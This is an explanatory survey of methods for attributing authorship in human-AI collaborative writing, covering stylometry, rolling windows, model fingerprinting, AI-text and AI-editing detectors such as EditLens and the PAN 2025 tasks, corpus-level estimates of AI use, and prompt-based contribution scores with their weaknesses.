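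An examiner who has samples of each maker's work can train a network to tell them apart. Chen and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human–Robot Collaborative Paintings*, did this with seven abstract paintings by one artist and eight by a robot arm. The network labelled 88.8% of patches correctly in paintings not used to train it. They then tested it on five canvases that the artist and robot had painted together, measuring its uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the network gives one maker a probability of 100% and 1 when it gives each 50%. A patch rated 75% human and 25% robot scores 0.81. Entropy was 64% higher in areas where the researchers could see both makers' strokes than in the unmixed paintings. This suggests a way to find mixed areas, but because the researchers picked those areas by eye, the result shows only that the network's uncertainty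 tends to match their judgment.

### Counting common words

The counterpart for text is stylometry, which attributes writing by measuring habits such as the frequency of common words. Its best-known early success was with the *Federalist* papers, essays of 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had competing claims to twelve of them. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared these twelve with essays known to be by each man. They counted words such as "upon", which a writer uses at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject, and avoided words such as "war", whose frequency depends on the subject.

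According to Time magazine, Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. A 2,000-word essay would therefore contain an average of six uses if Hamilton wrote it and about one-third of a use if Madison did. By a simple calculation, the word's complete absence from such an essay is about 290 times more probable if Madison wrote it than if Hamilton did. The real figure would be lower, because writers tend to use a word several times in one passage and then not at all in the next. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many words and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed essays, with odds of at least 80 to 1 for each.

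They had good samples of both men's writing, only two candidate authors, and essays they could treat as having one author each. A report written by a consultant and an AI agent has none of these advantages.

### Finding a boundary with a moving window

Researchers can also use stylometry to look for places where one author takes over from another. In rolling stylometry, they apply the same test to overlapping stretches of text, called windows, from beginning to end.

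Suppose one playwright wrote lines 1 to 300 of a play and another wrote lines 301 to 600. A 100-line window that covers lines 201 to 300 contains only the first writer's work. As the window moves forward, it includes more of the second writer's work, until at lines 301 to 400 it contains nothing else. If the estimated probability that the first writer wrote the text in the window exactly matched that writer's share of the lines, it would fall from 100% to 0% over 100 lines, passing 50% when the window covers lines 251 to 350. The examiner places the boundary in the middle of that window, after line 300. If the second writer's opening lines resemble the first writer's work, the examiner will place the boundary too late.

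*Henry VIII* appeared in the first collection of Shakespeare's works in 1623, but in 1850 James Spedding attributed many of its scenes to John Fletcher, partly because so many of their lines end on an extra unstressed syllable. Plecháč (2019), in *Relative contributions of Shakespeare and Fletcher in Henry VIII*, examined the play with a program that counted the 500 most frequent words and the 500 most frequent stress patterns in a 100-line window, which moved five lines at a time. He first tried the program on eight plays, four by each man, and it gave only 10 of 4,412 five-line groups to the wrong author. This shows that the two styles are easy to tell apart, but not how accurately the program places a boundary between authors, because none of those plays had one.

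On *Henry VIII*, the program largely agreed with Spedding. It put several changes of author at or near the ends of scenes. Those results are more convincing because it had no information about where scenes ended. In Act 3, scene 2, Spedding put the change at line 2081, while Plecháč's program put it at line 2200. Thomas Merriam, another scholar, had proposed five changes of author in that scene, with passages as short as 13 lines between them. A 100-line window is too long to confirm or rule out such short passages. The results for both scenes of Act 4 were ambiguous, and Spedding had doubts about that act too.

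Testing only the play as a whole would have missed the collaboration. *Stylometric Analysis of Early Modern Period English Plays* (2016), which used a different method, ranked Shakespeare first and Fletcher fourth for the whole play. When it tested each scene against only those two, Fletcher was the stronger candidate in several.

### How long the window must be

A short window locates a change of author more precisely but contains less evidence. Hamilton would use "upon" an average of 0.6 times in a 200-word window, so more than half of such windows would contain none even if he wrote them all. In 5,000 words he would use it about 15 times, so finding none would be surprising.

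Eder (2017) cites his earlier finding that a sample needs at least 5,000 words. OpenMethods' *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017) reports that he later found 2,000 words were enough in many cases, though some authors needed far more. The Computational Stylistics Group's *Rolling stylometry* demonstrates the technique on the *Roman de la Rose*, a medieval French poem that Guillaume de Lorris began and Jean de Meun continued. The demonstration uses 5,000-word windows that move 500 words at a time. Plecháč's windows were much shorter, perhaps 800 words, but he had only two candidates and could also use the rhythm of the verse.

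The consultant typed only 1,200 of her report's 8,000 words. Even if they were all in one place, they would fill less than a quarter of a 5,000-word window. If she had scattered them through the report, a moving window would show no boundary.

Homogeneous mixed text poses a further problem. *Who could be behind QAnon?* (2023) notes that when several authors work on the same passages, they can produce a new style that matches none of their own.

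*Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) is closer to the examiner's position, because it tested whether a program that grouped speeches by style alone would separate individual speechwriters, and it did not. Stylometry was better at separating groups the researchers had proposed in advance, such as scripted and ad-libbed delivery, or Donald Trump's tweets from an Android phone and those from an iPhone, which the researchers assumed his staff had written. An examiner is therefore more likely to succeed by testing a specific suspicion about one section than by using a program to work out how many people wrote the report.

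### Whether AI models have a hand

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models have recognisable styles. The researchers collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained a classifier on most of the answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

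Word choice accounted for much of the difference between the models. When the researchers shuffled the words of every answer and trained a new classifier, it still reached 88.9% accuracy. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Layout alone, with every word replaced by a marker, gave 73.1%. Accuracy stopped improving much after about 256 tokens, far less text than Eder needed for human authors. But the classifier had 10,000 examples of each model's answers to similar requests, and nobody has that many from a consultant.

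Code also contains clues to which model wrote it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models write 32,000 programs in C. Their classifier identified the right model among five in 95.4% of cases, and distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o in 97.6%. The tasks were variations on 300 templates, such as sorting a list or connecting to a server, so accuracy could be lower on an unfamiliar kind of program. Clues include variable names, comments, indentation and the structure of loops. Tools that standardise a program's layout don't change the structure of its loops.

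These classifiers choose from a fixed list of models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. If the consultant used a model that isn't on the examiner's list, the classifier will still attribute the text to a listed model.

### Prompts, updates and editing

One model can write in more than one way. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026) found that a polite prompt did not significantly change a model's style, but that giving a model a persona changed its answers to a physics question from terse calculation to friendly explanation. If the consultant had asked the agent to write one section for engineers and another for the public, the report could look like the work of two writers.

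This flexibility has limits. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) suggests that training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at imitating different kinds of people. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given examples of ordinary people's writing still struggled to imitate it, particularly when it was informal. Newer models may do better.

The examiner needs samples from the model version in use at the time, because samples can go out of date when a model is updated. GPT-4.1's code has been successfully told apart from GPT-4o's, which implies that a new version can write noticeably different code. Other versions are hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right only 59.8% of the time on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, where guessing would give 25%. Models from different companies can also become more alike. After the researchers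 trained two models on the same set of ChatGPT conversations, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) warns that such convergence could make code increasingly difficult to attribute.

Much of the signal can survive rewriting by another model. Sun and colleagues' classifiers were still 91.4% accurate after a paraphrase and 58.1% after a summary. But they trained a new classifier on text rewritten in the same way, and an examiner seldom knows how somebody rewrote a text. The evidence on code is less encouraging. Bisztray and colleagues cite one detector of AI code whose accuracy score fell from 0.95 to 0.65 (1 is perfect) after another model paraphrased the code. They also cite a study in which deliberate edits fooled two leading classifiers that tell human programmers apart in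 99% of attempts.

When people edit an AI draft, its style moves only part of the way towards their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The edited texts moved towards each person's unaided style but remained closer to the AI's. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than the editor's own unaided writing. The participants nevertheless thought the edited texts represented their style just as well as their unaided writing did. An examiner who compared texts edited by two different people could easily conclude that one person had written both.

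*Voice Under Revision* (2026) raises the possibility that when an AI revises a person's writing, it alters the features stylometry measures without leaving visible traces.

### What a difference in style proves

A clear difference in style between two parts of a work is good evidence that something changed in how they were made, but only if it is larger than the differences within comparable work by one maker. Even a single author writes a list of recommendations differently from a description of methods, so the examiner should measure how much such sections differ in other reports that one person wrote alone.

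Suppose the consultant's section on clay soil passes that test. The agent may have written that section while she wrote the rest. She may have pasted it from an old report of her own. Or the agent may have drafted everything, and she edited every section except that one. All three histories would put a boundary in the same place, so the style cannot show which is true. Finding the same paragraphs in an old report of hers would quickly show that she had pasted them, much as the record of the repainted river helps explain the bottom of the *Baptism*.

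The lack of a difference proves even less. If the agent had rewritten the whole report on the last day, it would have removed any difference between the consultant's sentences and its own. The report would then read as the work of one writer, although most of its findings were hers.

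## Estimating AI writing and editing from the text alone

A detector compares a text with outside writing, so it doesn't rely on differences between the parts of a report, as comparing those parts with each other does. Its developers train it on many texts by people and by AI models, and it estimates which group a new text resembles more. Most detectors classify a text as AI-written or not. Newer ones try to identify the passages an AI wrote, determine how a person and an AI shared the writing, or score how much an AI has edited a person's text.

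### Why yes-or-no detectors fail on mixed text

A typical detector gives a whole text one score and labels the text AI-generated if the score passes a threshold. Texts that mix human and AI writing often score in the middle, where small differences in style can change the result. In *PaLD*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2025) had a language model replace more and more of each of two human-written texts. A standard detector still classified one as human when the model had written up to 75% of it, but classified the other as AI-generated once the model had written 25%.

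Light editing causes a similar problem. Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi had four language models polish 300 human texts, with instructions ranging from making extremely minor changes to altering 75% of the words. Thai and colleagues recount that yes-or-no detectors often classified even lightly polished texts as AI-generated. If the consultant had written her whole report and then asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar, a detector might give the same result as if the chatbot had written everything.

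Whether it is a false positive to label a person's AI-polished text as AI depends on what counts as AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) points out that researchers in this field set their own criteria, sometimes without stating them. Two detectors could therefore give identical answers on the same polished texts and still have very different published error rates.

### Boundaries, sentences and percentages

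In the simplest kind of mixed text, a person writes the opening, an AI continues, and the program has to find the single point where the author changes. Real collaboration is often messier. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the CoAuthor writing sessions with GPT-3, authorship often changed from one sentence to the next. Writers also edited the suggestions they accepted, and many stretches written by the person or the AI alone were too short to show much style.

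PaLD looks for AI-written sentences anywhere in a text. Detectors do badly on single sentences, so PaLD joins several and scores them together. A three-sentence passage has six selections to try: each sentence alone and each pair. For each selection, the program subtracts the score of the remaining sentences from the score of the selected ones. It attributes the selection with the largest difference to the AI. A 20-sentence passage has more than a million selections, so the program can use a faster search that tries only some of them.

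PaLD can also estimate what percentage of a text an AI wrote. Lei and colleagues deleted random sentences from human texts and had GPT-4o fill the gaps to make texts with known AI shares. They then recorded the range of detector scores at each share. Given a new text, PaLD finds the share that best explains the text's score and reports it with a margin of error, for example 33% plus or minus 12 points. The margin is necessary because texts with different AI shares can have the same score. The percentage also depends on whether sentences or characters are counted. In one example, an AI wrote two of the four sentences in a restaurant review, which is 50% of the sentences but 55% of the characters.

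These methods assume that every sentence has one author. If the agent has rewritten the consultant's sentences, there is no correct label to find.

### The six classes of PAN 2025

In 2025, PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions, set the broader task of sorting texts into six classes according to how people and AI had produced them. The best system, by Dominik Macko, achieved an average F1 score of 65% across the classes. F1 combines the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there with the share of texts belonging to the class that were assigned to it. This table shows how the system did on each class, calculated from the results that Bevendorff and colleagues published.

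| How the text was made | Test texts | Labelled correctly | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote all of it | 34,509 | 63% | Person wrote it, AI polished it (33%) |
| A person wrote it, an AI polished it | 43,154 | 85% | AI wrote it and disguised it (6%) |
| An AI wrote it, an AI disguised it as human | 25,234 | 68% | Person wrote it, AI polished it (24%) |
| A person began it, an AI continued | 22,802 | 74% | AI wrote it and disguised it (13%) |
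| A person and an AI each wrote parts | 12,500 | 95% | Person wrote it, AI polished it (2%) |
| An AI wrote it, a person edited it | 2,557 | 2% | Person wrote it, AI polished it (39%) |

The system reported AI polishing in a third of the texts that people had written alone. If a school bans all AI help, such a report would be a false accusation against the student.

It did worst when a person had edited an AI's draft, as the consultant would have done if she had revised the agent's report. It credited the person with the draft and the AI with the polish in 39% of these texts. No other entrant recognised even 10% of texts of this kind. One cause was that only 1,368 of the 288,918 training texts were human-edited AI drafts, but Bevendorff and colleagues also think that human edits hide where a text came from.

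The 95% result for texts written partly by people and partly by AI is less impressive than it looks, because all of those test texts came from one dataset whose makers had joined blocks of human and AI sentences in a few fixed patterns. People who write with an AI seldom produce text with such regular patterns.

Results also varied with the source of the texts. Macko's system correctly classified 97% of one set of peer reviews and 53% of another. The easier set contained only polished human reviews and disguised AI reviews, with none written by a person alone. The organisers also collected emails, letters, reports and software documentation from their own work. They had GPT-4o polish their drafts, then edited the results for actual use. On this set, the closest to the consultant's report, the winning system classified only 40% of the texts correctly.

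In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use four classes to separate who created a text from who edited it. Their program tries to identify the creator from how the argument is organised, and the editor from the style of short units such as clauses. They report that it beat 12 other methods with few false alarms. The approach should have trouble when the editor also reorganises the argument, which anyone can ask a chatbot to do. PAN has dropped the six classes and, in *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, went back to classifying each text as written by a human or an AI.

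### How EditLens measures editing

EditLens estimates how much an AI has changed a person's original text, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't identify who wrote which words.

To train it, Thai and colleagues needed pairs of texts whose distance they could measure, so they had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit human-written reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before 2022. The 303 editing instructions included "Remove any filler words" and "Make this an A paper". The models also wrote new texts to match the human ones, as examples of fully AI-generated writing. The training set had about 60,000 texts.

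The researchers measured the distance between each original and its edited version in two ways. One was cosine distance. A separate model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

The soft n-gram measure compares phrases in the edited text with phrases in the original. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and "soft" means that two phrases match if they have nearly the same meaning, even if the words differ. For example, "the joints of older pipes" in the agent's rewrite would probably match "the joints on old pipes" in the consultant's original. If seven out of ten phrases in the edited text have a match, the distance is 0.30, the share without one. Deleting text doesn't increase this distance, because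 every phrase that remains still has its match.

Thai and colleagues then converted the distances into scores. They chose a lower limit, below which an edit is too small to count, and an upper limit, above which they treat the text as fully AI-generated. For a distance d between the limits,

score = (d − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The soft n-gram limits are 0.06 and 0.72, so a distance of 0.30 gives a score of (0.30 − 0.06) / (0.72 − 0.06), or 0.36. The cosine limits are 0.03 and 0.15, so a distance of 0.09 gives a score of 0.5. A score of 0.5 means that the distance is halfway between two limits the researchers chose, not that the AI wrote half the words.

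For the preprint of October 2025, three people judged the degree of AI editing, and the researchers compared their judgments with both measures. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.67 for cosine distance and 0.66 for soft n-grams. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, regarded about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement fell to about 0.5 when the researchers sorted the scores into four levels. The measures follow human judgment loosely, and three people are a small sample.

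An examiner rarely has the original text, so the researchers trained a language model to predict the score from the edited text alone. The model assigns a probability to each of four levels of editing, and the predicted score is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. If two neighbouring levels each have a probability of 50%, the score falls halfway between them.

A prediction from the text alone is an average over the ways the text could have been written. If half of the texts that read like a certain report are drafts the AI barely touched, with a true score of 0.1, and the other half are drafts it thoroughly rewrote, with a true score of 0.9, the best prediction on average is 0.5, which is wrong for every one.

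### Results and who produced them

In the final version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Thai and colleagues report an F1 of 94.7% on yes-or-no classification and 90.4% on sorting texts into human, AI-generated and mixed. In the preprint, the gain came from AI-edited texts, on which EditLens scored 86.8%, the commercial detector GPTZero 50.9%, and an earlier yes-or-no detector from the company Pangram 43.2%. All three scored much higher on fully AI-generated text.

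EditLens's three-way F1 of 90.4% came from tests on the kinds of text it had trained on, which gave it an advantage. In the preprint, the score fell to 86.6% on emails from the energy company Enron and to 85.0% on texts written or edited by Llama 3.3, a model left out of the training data.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Katherine Thai developed EditLens as an intern at Pangram and later joined the company. Her co-author Emi (2026) writes in *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026*, on Pangram's website, that the company's commercial detector, Pangram 3.0, is based on EditLens. He also announces a smaller free version for researchers, which has a higher false positive rate. Outside tests of the free version therefore don't measure the error rate of the product Pangram sells.

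### Why an editing score doesn't identify the author

The preprint's checks suggest that EditLens responds specifically to AI editing. When an AI edited a human text once, the score rose by an average of 0.38, and it kept rising over five successive edits. When an AI edited AI-generated text, the score hardly changed. When people edited AI text, the score fell in 89% of cases, by an average of 0.33.

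A mid-range score could therefore mean that the consultant wrote a draft and the agent edited it, or the reverse. EditLens measures how much the text changed, not who wrote the first version or whose ideas it contains.

Thai and colleagues ran 197 human-written texts through nine of Grammarly's standard commands and collected 1,768 results. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. But a summary can consist entirely of the writer's own points, while a more detailed version usually contains material the writer never supplied. The score alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, which someone checking who contributed what would want to treat very differently.

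A single score also doesn't show how the editing is spread. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and measures separately how much of the text was edited (scope) and how heavily (intensity). Multiplying the two gives the overall amount. The consultant's report would score 0.20 if an AI lightly edited 80% of it, at an intensity of 0.25, or heavily rewrote 25% of it, at an intensity of 0.80. The first pattern looks like proofreading, while the second gives the examiner a section to ask about. *MixDetect*'s overall scores rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94, though both could share the same mistakes.

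### Error rates in other tests

A detector's overall score can hide serious faults. PAN's 2025 competition also had a yes-or-no task, in which the best of 24 detectors wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts as AI and missed 1.8% of AI texts. Another detector flagged every human text and still scored 0.87 out of 1 overall, partly because the test had far more AI texts than human ones. An examiner should ask for a detector's false positive rate first.

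Genre has a large effect on the false positive rate. On 22 human texts of kinds the detectors hadn't been trained on, including letters, speeches and encyclopedia articles, the average rate was 15%. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this to two of the texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but two texts out of 22 could account for at most 9%. Most of the detectors were trained on novels, essays and news, so a low error rate on essays gives little assurance about treaties or engineering reports.

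Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence, so *LAMCL* (2026), a method for detecting machine-revised text, takes length into account in training. The best commercial detectors may have largely overcome this problem for text with a single author. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one of them, Pangram, had error rates near zero even on passages of 50 words or fewer. They compared fully human with fully AI-generated passages, so their result doesn't extend to a paragraph that the consultant and the agent both worked on.

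Writers working in a second language have had particular reason to worry about being falsely flagged. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written. Many early detectors relied on surprisal, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words. Newer evidence is more encouraging but incomplete. Macko's system classified 81% of texts correctly in a PAN dataset built mainly on essays by Asian learners of English, but that figure covers human, AI and mixed versions together, so it doesn't show how often human writing was wrongly flagged. Thai says that non-native speakers who reviewed for ICLR were pleased that EditLens hadn't falsely flagged reviews they had translated or smoothed with AI. This is weak evidence, because it comes from satisfied users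 quoted by the seller, and reviewers whose work was wrongly flagged may not have written to the company.

New models can also change the error rates. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) used 14 simple measures of style to separate human from AI-generated text. The measures were right more than 90% of the time for seven of eight models, but 79% of the time for GPT-OSS 120B. This result doesn't show how well a stronger detector would do on that model.

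Shan and colleagues also compared AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones. AI-generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than human writing and used words more evenly. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than their originals and used words less evenly. Because AI editing and AI generation leave different signs, a detector trained only on fully AI-generated text may rely on the wrong ones. Simple style measures were better at telling edited from generated text, while neural detectors were better at detecting whether an AI had edited a text at all. Using both gave the best results.

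Paraphrasing generally makes AI text harder to detect.

### Estimating the AI share of a large collection

Evidence too weak to judge one document can still give a good estimate for thousands. Suppose that human peer reviewers use the word "meticulous" in one sentence per 1,000, and that an AI uses it in 20. If a conference's reviews contain it in five sentences per 1,000, the AI's share of the sentences is

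(5 − 1) / (20 − 1) = 21%

With 10,000 reviews of 20 sentences each, the word would appear about 1,000 times, and chance would typically move the estimate by less than one percentage point. In a single review, the word is almost useless, because about two-thirds of reviews written entirely by the AI wouldn't contain it and a few human reviews would.

More reviews reduce the effect of chance but don't correct wrong assumptions. If human reviewers had picked up the word from reading AI text and now used it in two sentences per 1,000, the true share would be 17%. The estimate also depends on knowing how the AI writes, which varies with the model and the prompt.

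Weixin Liang and colleagues applied this approach to reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They counted many different adjectives in the reviews and looked for the share of AI text that made those counts most probable. In 2024 they estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. The same group later estimated that the share in computer science papers was up to 22% by September 2024.

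Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated AI use without samples of AI writing. They used word frequencies in biomedical abstracts from before ChatGPT to predict how often each word should appear in 2024, then looked for words that were far more common than predicted. They concluded that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. This figure is a minimum because AI-edited abstracts may contain none of those words. It isn't directly comparable with the percentages from Liang's group, which estimated the share of text rather than the share of abstracts.

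Researchers can also run a good detector on every document and add up the results. Pangram did this for about 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews and classified 21% as fully AI-generated, *Nature* reported in November 2025. If the detector's error rates are known, researchers can correct the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector caught 95% of the AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The true share would then be (21 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 21.3%. The errors would hardly affect the estimate, but about 600 reviews would be wrongly flagged, and the calculation couldn't identify which ones.

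Some evidence, such as made-up references, can support a decision about a single paper, because people can look up whether a reference exists. They have no comparable way to check an AI-like style. ICLR (2026) reports that at least three people examined each submission flagged for made-up references, and that the conference rejected those in which they confirmed the problem.

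## Judging a person's share from a saved prompt

A detector can't tell from the finished report alone whether the agent polished the consultant's full draft or wrote everything from a one-line request. If the consultant saved her prompt, the examiner can compare it with the report to see how much of the report it already contained. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a percentage.

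### Scoring a text with and without its prompt

The examiner runs the finished text through a language model twice, once on its own and once with the prompt in front of it. Each time, she adds up the surprisal of all the text's tokens. Then

score = 1 − (surprisal given the prompt) / (surprisal without the prompt)

If the total is 100 without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 60%. Xie and colleagues treat this 60% as the person's share of the information in the text and the other 40% as the model's.

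The same calculation works for a single word. In the earlier example, "leak" had a probability of 0.05 after "Pipes laid in clay tend to", which is a surprisal of 3.0. Suppose the consultant's prompt mentions leaks, which raises the probability to 0.50. The surprisal falls to 0.7, so the score for that word is 1 − 0.7/3.0, or 77%. If a misleading prompt makes a text harder to predict, the score is negative.

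The method needs no training data, but it needs a model whose probabilities the examiner can see. If the original model's provider doesn't release them, she can use another model instead, which Xie and colleagues also studied. When no prompt survives, they offer a second formula that replaces the surprisal given the prompt with a fixed amount per token. They intend the result as a minimum for the person's share.

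### The evidence for the score

Xie and colleagues compared prompts that contained a complete draft to polish, a summary, a title, or only a subject. The scores fell in that order, as the person supplied less. Amin and colleagues reproduced the pattern on 30 news items with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The average score fell from 85% for a complete draft to 49% for only a subject, although only 23 of the 30 items followed the order strictly.

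Human judges also agreed with the score in 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts, picking the higher-scoring text as the one with more human contribution. This support is limited, because the researchers had chosen only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points and had told the judges to think of contribution as a share of information. The result shows that the score tracks information in fairly clear cases, but it doesn't establish whether information is the right thing to measure.

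The score also held up when Xie and colleagues tried to manipulate it by asking the model to use rare words or imitate human style.

A prompt that only names a subject scores 49%, even though the person has hardly written half the article, because the formula compares it with no prompt at all, when the model doesn't even know that the text will be a news story. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) object in *Value Over Language Model* that this baseline is too generous, because even the least informative real request describes a task. On Llama's scale for news, a score of 60% falls between supplying a title and supplying a summary, so it doesn't mean that the person did most of the work. Other models and kinds of text have different scales. Scientific abstracts that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, wrote from titles alone averaged 79%.

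### The context-swap audit

In October 2026 Amin and colleagues raised a more basic objection. In the original tests, the prompts with more information also contained more of the article's substance, so the tests couldn't show whether the score measures information or substance. To separate the two, the researchers added random codes such as "PX-7A9-A11" and made-up measurements, which carry information but no substance.

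Their context-swap audit starts with a news article that a model generated from a title. The researchers add a line with eight codes to the end of the article, then score this text with three prompts. One prompt contains the same eight codes, one contains no codes, and one contains different codes of the same kind. The text never changes, so any difference in the score must come from the prompt.

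Seven models, with between 3.8 billion and 753 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each wrote and scored articles for 300 news items. Putting the matching codes in the prompt raised every article's score, and raised the average by 32 to 51 points, depending on the model. Llama's articles averaged 17% with no codes in the prompt, about 43% with the wrong codes and 68% with the matching ones. The wrong codes helped because they made the layout of the extra line predictable. Across the seven models, scores were 16 to 29 points higher with the matching codes than with the wrong ones, and that difference comes from exact copying. Three of the models gave similar results on 200 scientific abstracts.

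In a separate test, closer to normal use, the researchers put the codes in the prompt and asked the model to work them into the article. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's articles averaged 85% when the scoring model had the full prompt and 15% when it had the same request without the codes. If a writing program had added the codes to a student's request without showing the student, its maker and the student's teacher could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

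Amin and colleagues also added the line of codes to articles that Llama had written with different amounts of human help. This table gives the average scores, calculated from their results for the 30 news items.

| What the person supplied | Article without codes | Codes in article and prompt | Codes in article only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete draft to polish | 85% | 84% | 48% |
| Summary | 71% | 76% | 31% |
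| Title | 54% | 67% | 17% |
| Subject | 49% | 63% | 14% |

The codes help most when the person supplied the least. When Llama worked them into the article itself, a title with eight codes scored 20 points higher than a title alone, and also higher than a summary.

The last column shows a greater risk to an honest writer. Someone who wrote a complete draft scores 48% if the codes are missing from the saved prompt, about the same as someone who named a subject and added no codes. This could happen to the consultant if she attached a spreadsheet of pipe numbers and the examiner had only her typed message.

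The codes are a clumsy way to cheat, because any reader would wonder why they were there. Less obvious tricks hardly worked. In a small trial, requiring two rare words in the article raised the score by about three points, and requiring two common words raised it by about as much. This agrees with the manipulation tests by Xie and colleagues. The greater risk is in ordinary reports, which are full of names, reference numbers and measurements that affect the score in the same way without anyone trying to cheat.

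### Why copied codes earn so much credit

The cause is in the formula. Divide a text into passages, and let S be a passage's surprisal without the prompt and T its surprisal with the prompt. Each passage has its own score, 1 − T/S. The score of the whole text is the average of these scores, weighted by each passage's share of the total S. To see why, multiply a passage's weight by its own score:

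(S / total S) × (1 − T/S) = (S − T) / total S

Adding this up over all the passages gives (total S − total T) / total S, which is the original formula.

Amin and colleagues give the example of an article with a surprisal of 400 and a score of 0.40, followed by a line of codes with a surprisal of 100 and a score of 0.95. The article has 80% of the weight and the codes have 20%, so the whole text scores

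0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The totals give the same answer. With the prompt, the article's surprisal is 240 and the codes' is 5, so the score is 1 − 245/500 = 0.51. The codes raise the score by 11 points without adding anything to the story.

A passage's length or importance affects its weight only through its surprisal. Fluent AI prose has a surprisal of about 1 per token, while a random code has several times that. In the audit, eight codes together had about half the total surprisal of one of Llama's roughly 200-word articles.

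Suppose the consultant's report includes a sentence explaining why she ranked pipes by the likely cost of a burst, and a table of pipe numbers the water company gave her. Without her prompt, the sentence has a surprisal of 40 and the table has 600. If her prompt makes both almost certain, she gets 15 times as much credit for the table as for the decision that shaped the whole ranking.

The weighting also explains the first row of the table. Adding codes moves the whole text's score towards the codes' own score, which was about 84% for Llama. A polished human draft already scored about that, so adding codes didn't raise its score.

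The formula for cases with no prompt has a similar fault, because its result depends only on the text's average surprisal per token. It divides a fixed amount, 0.55 for Llama, by that average and subtracts the quotient from 1. Adding eight codes raised the average to about 1.71, which raised the estimate from 36% to 68%. Random characters would score above 90%.

A teacher or client who asks about a person's contribution usually means something other than the information that person supplied. Xie and colleagues themselves caution that supplying information isn't the same as creativity or authorship. A defender of the score could still argue consistently that the codes are information the person supplied, and in a laboratory protocol a sample number may be the most important thing on the page.

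### What a prompt and a text cannot establish

Even if someone corrected the weighting, the score would still credit the consultant with everything in the prompt, and she may not have written it.

AI systems now write many prompts. OpenAI's *Prompt generation* describes a button that turns a short description of a task into a detailed prompt. OpenAI instructs the model to keep any guidelines and examples the user supplied and to add missing elements, so the finished prompt can mix the user's ideas with the model's. Anthropic offers developers similar tools for drafting and improving prompts. Agents also write prompts for one another. The blogger Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a system in which a lead agent divides a query into subtasks and describes each to another agent.

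Amin and colleagues prove that this possibility limits every method that uses only the prompt and the text. Their proof needs two ways of producing the work that leave the same evidence. In the consultant's original case, she put four of the report's five findings in the prompt after talking to the engineers, so her share of the findings is 80%. If she had instead pasted those four findings from another chatbot's outline, her share would be 0%.

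1. The prompt and the report are identical in both versions.
2. A method that sees only these two documents must give the same estimate in both. Call it *a*.
3. The error is the distance between *a* and 80 in the original version, and between *a* and 0 in the altered one.
4. The distance from 0 to *a* plus the distance from *a* to 80 is at least 80, so the two errors add up to at least 80 points.
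5. If both errors were below 40, they would add up to less than 80. At least one of them must therefore be 40 points or more.

The best estimate is 40%, which is off by 40 points in both versions, whereas 80% would be exactly right in one and off by 80 points in the other. For any contribution, the larger of the two errors is at least half of what the person contributed in the version where the prompt was hers. Choosing the estimate at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two versions still add up to at least 80 points. The possible error is larger when the prompt seems to show a larger contribution.

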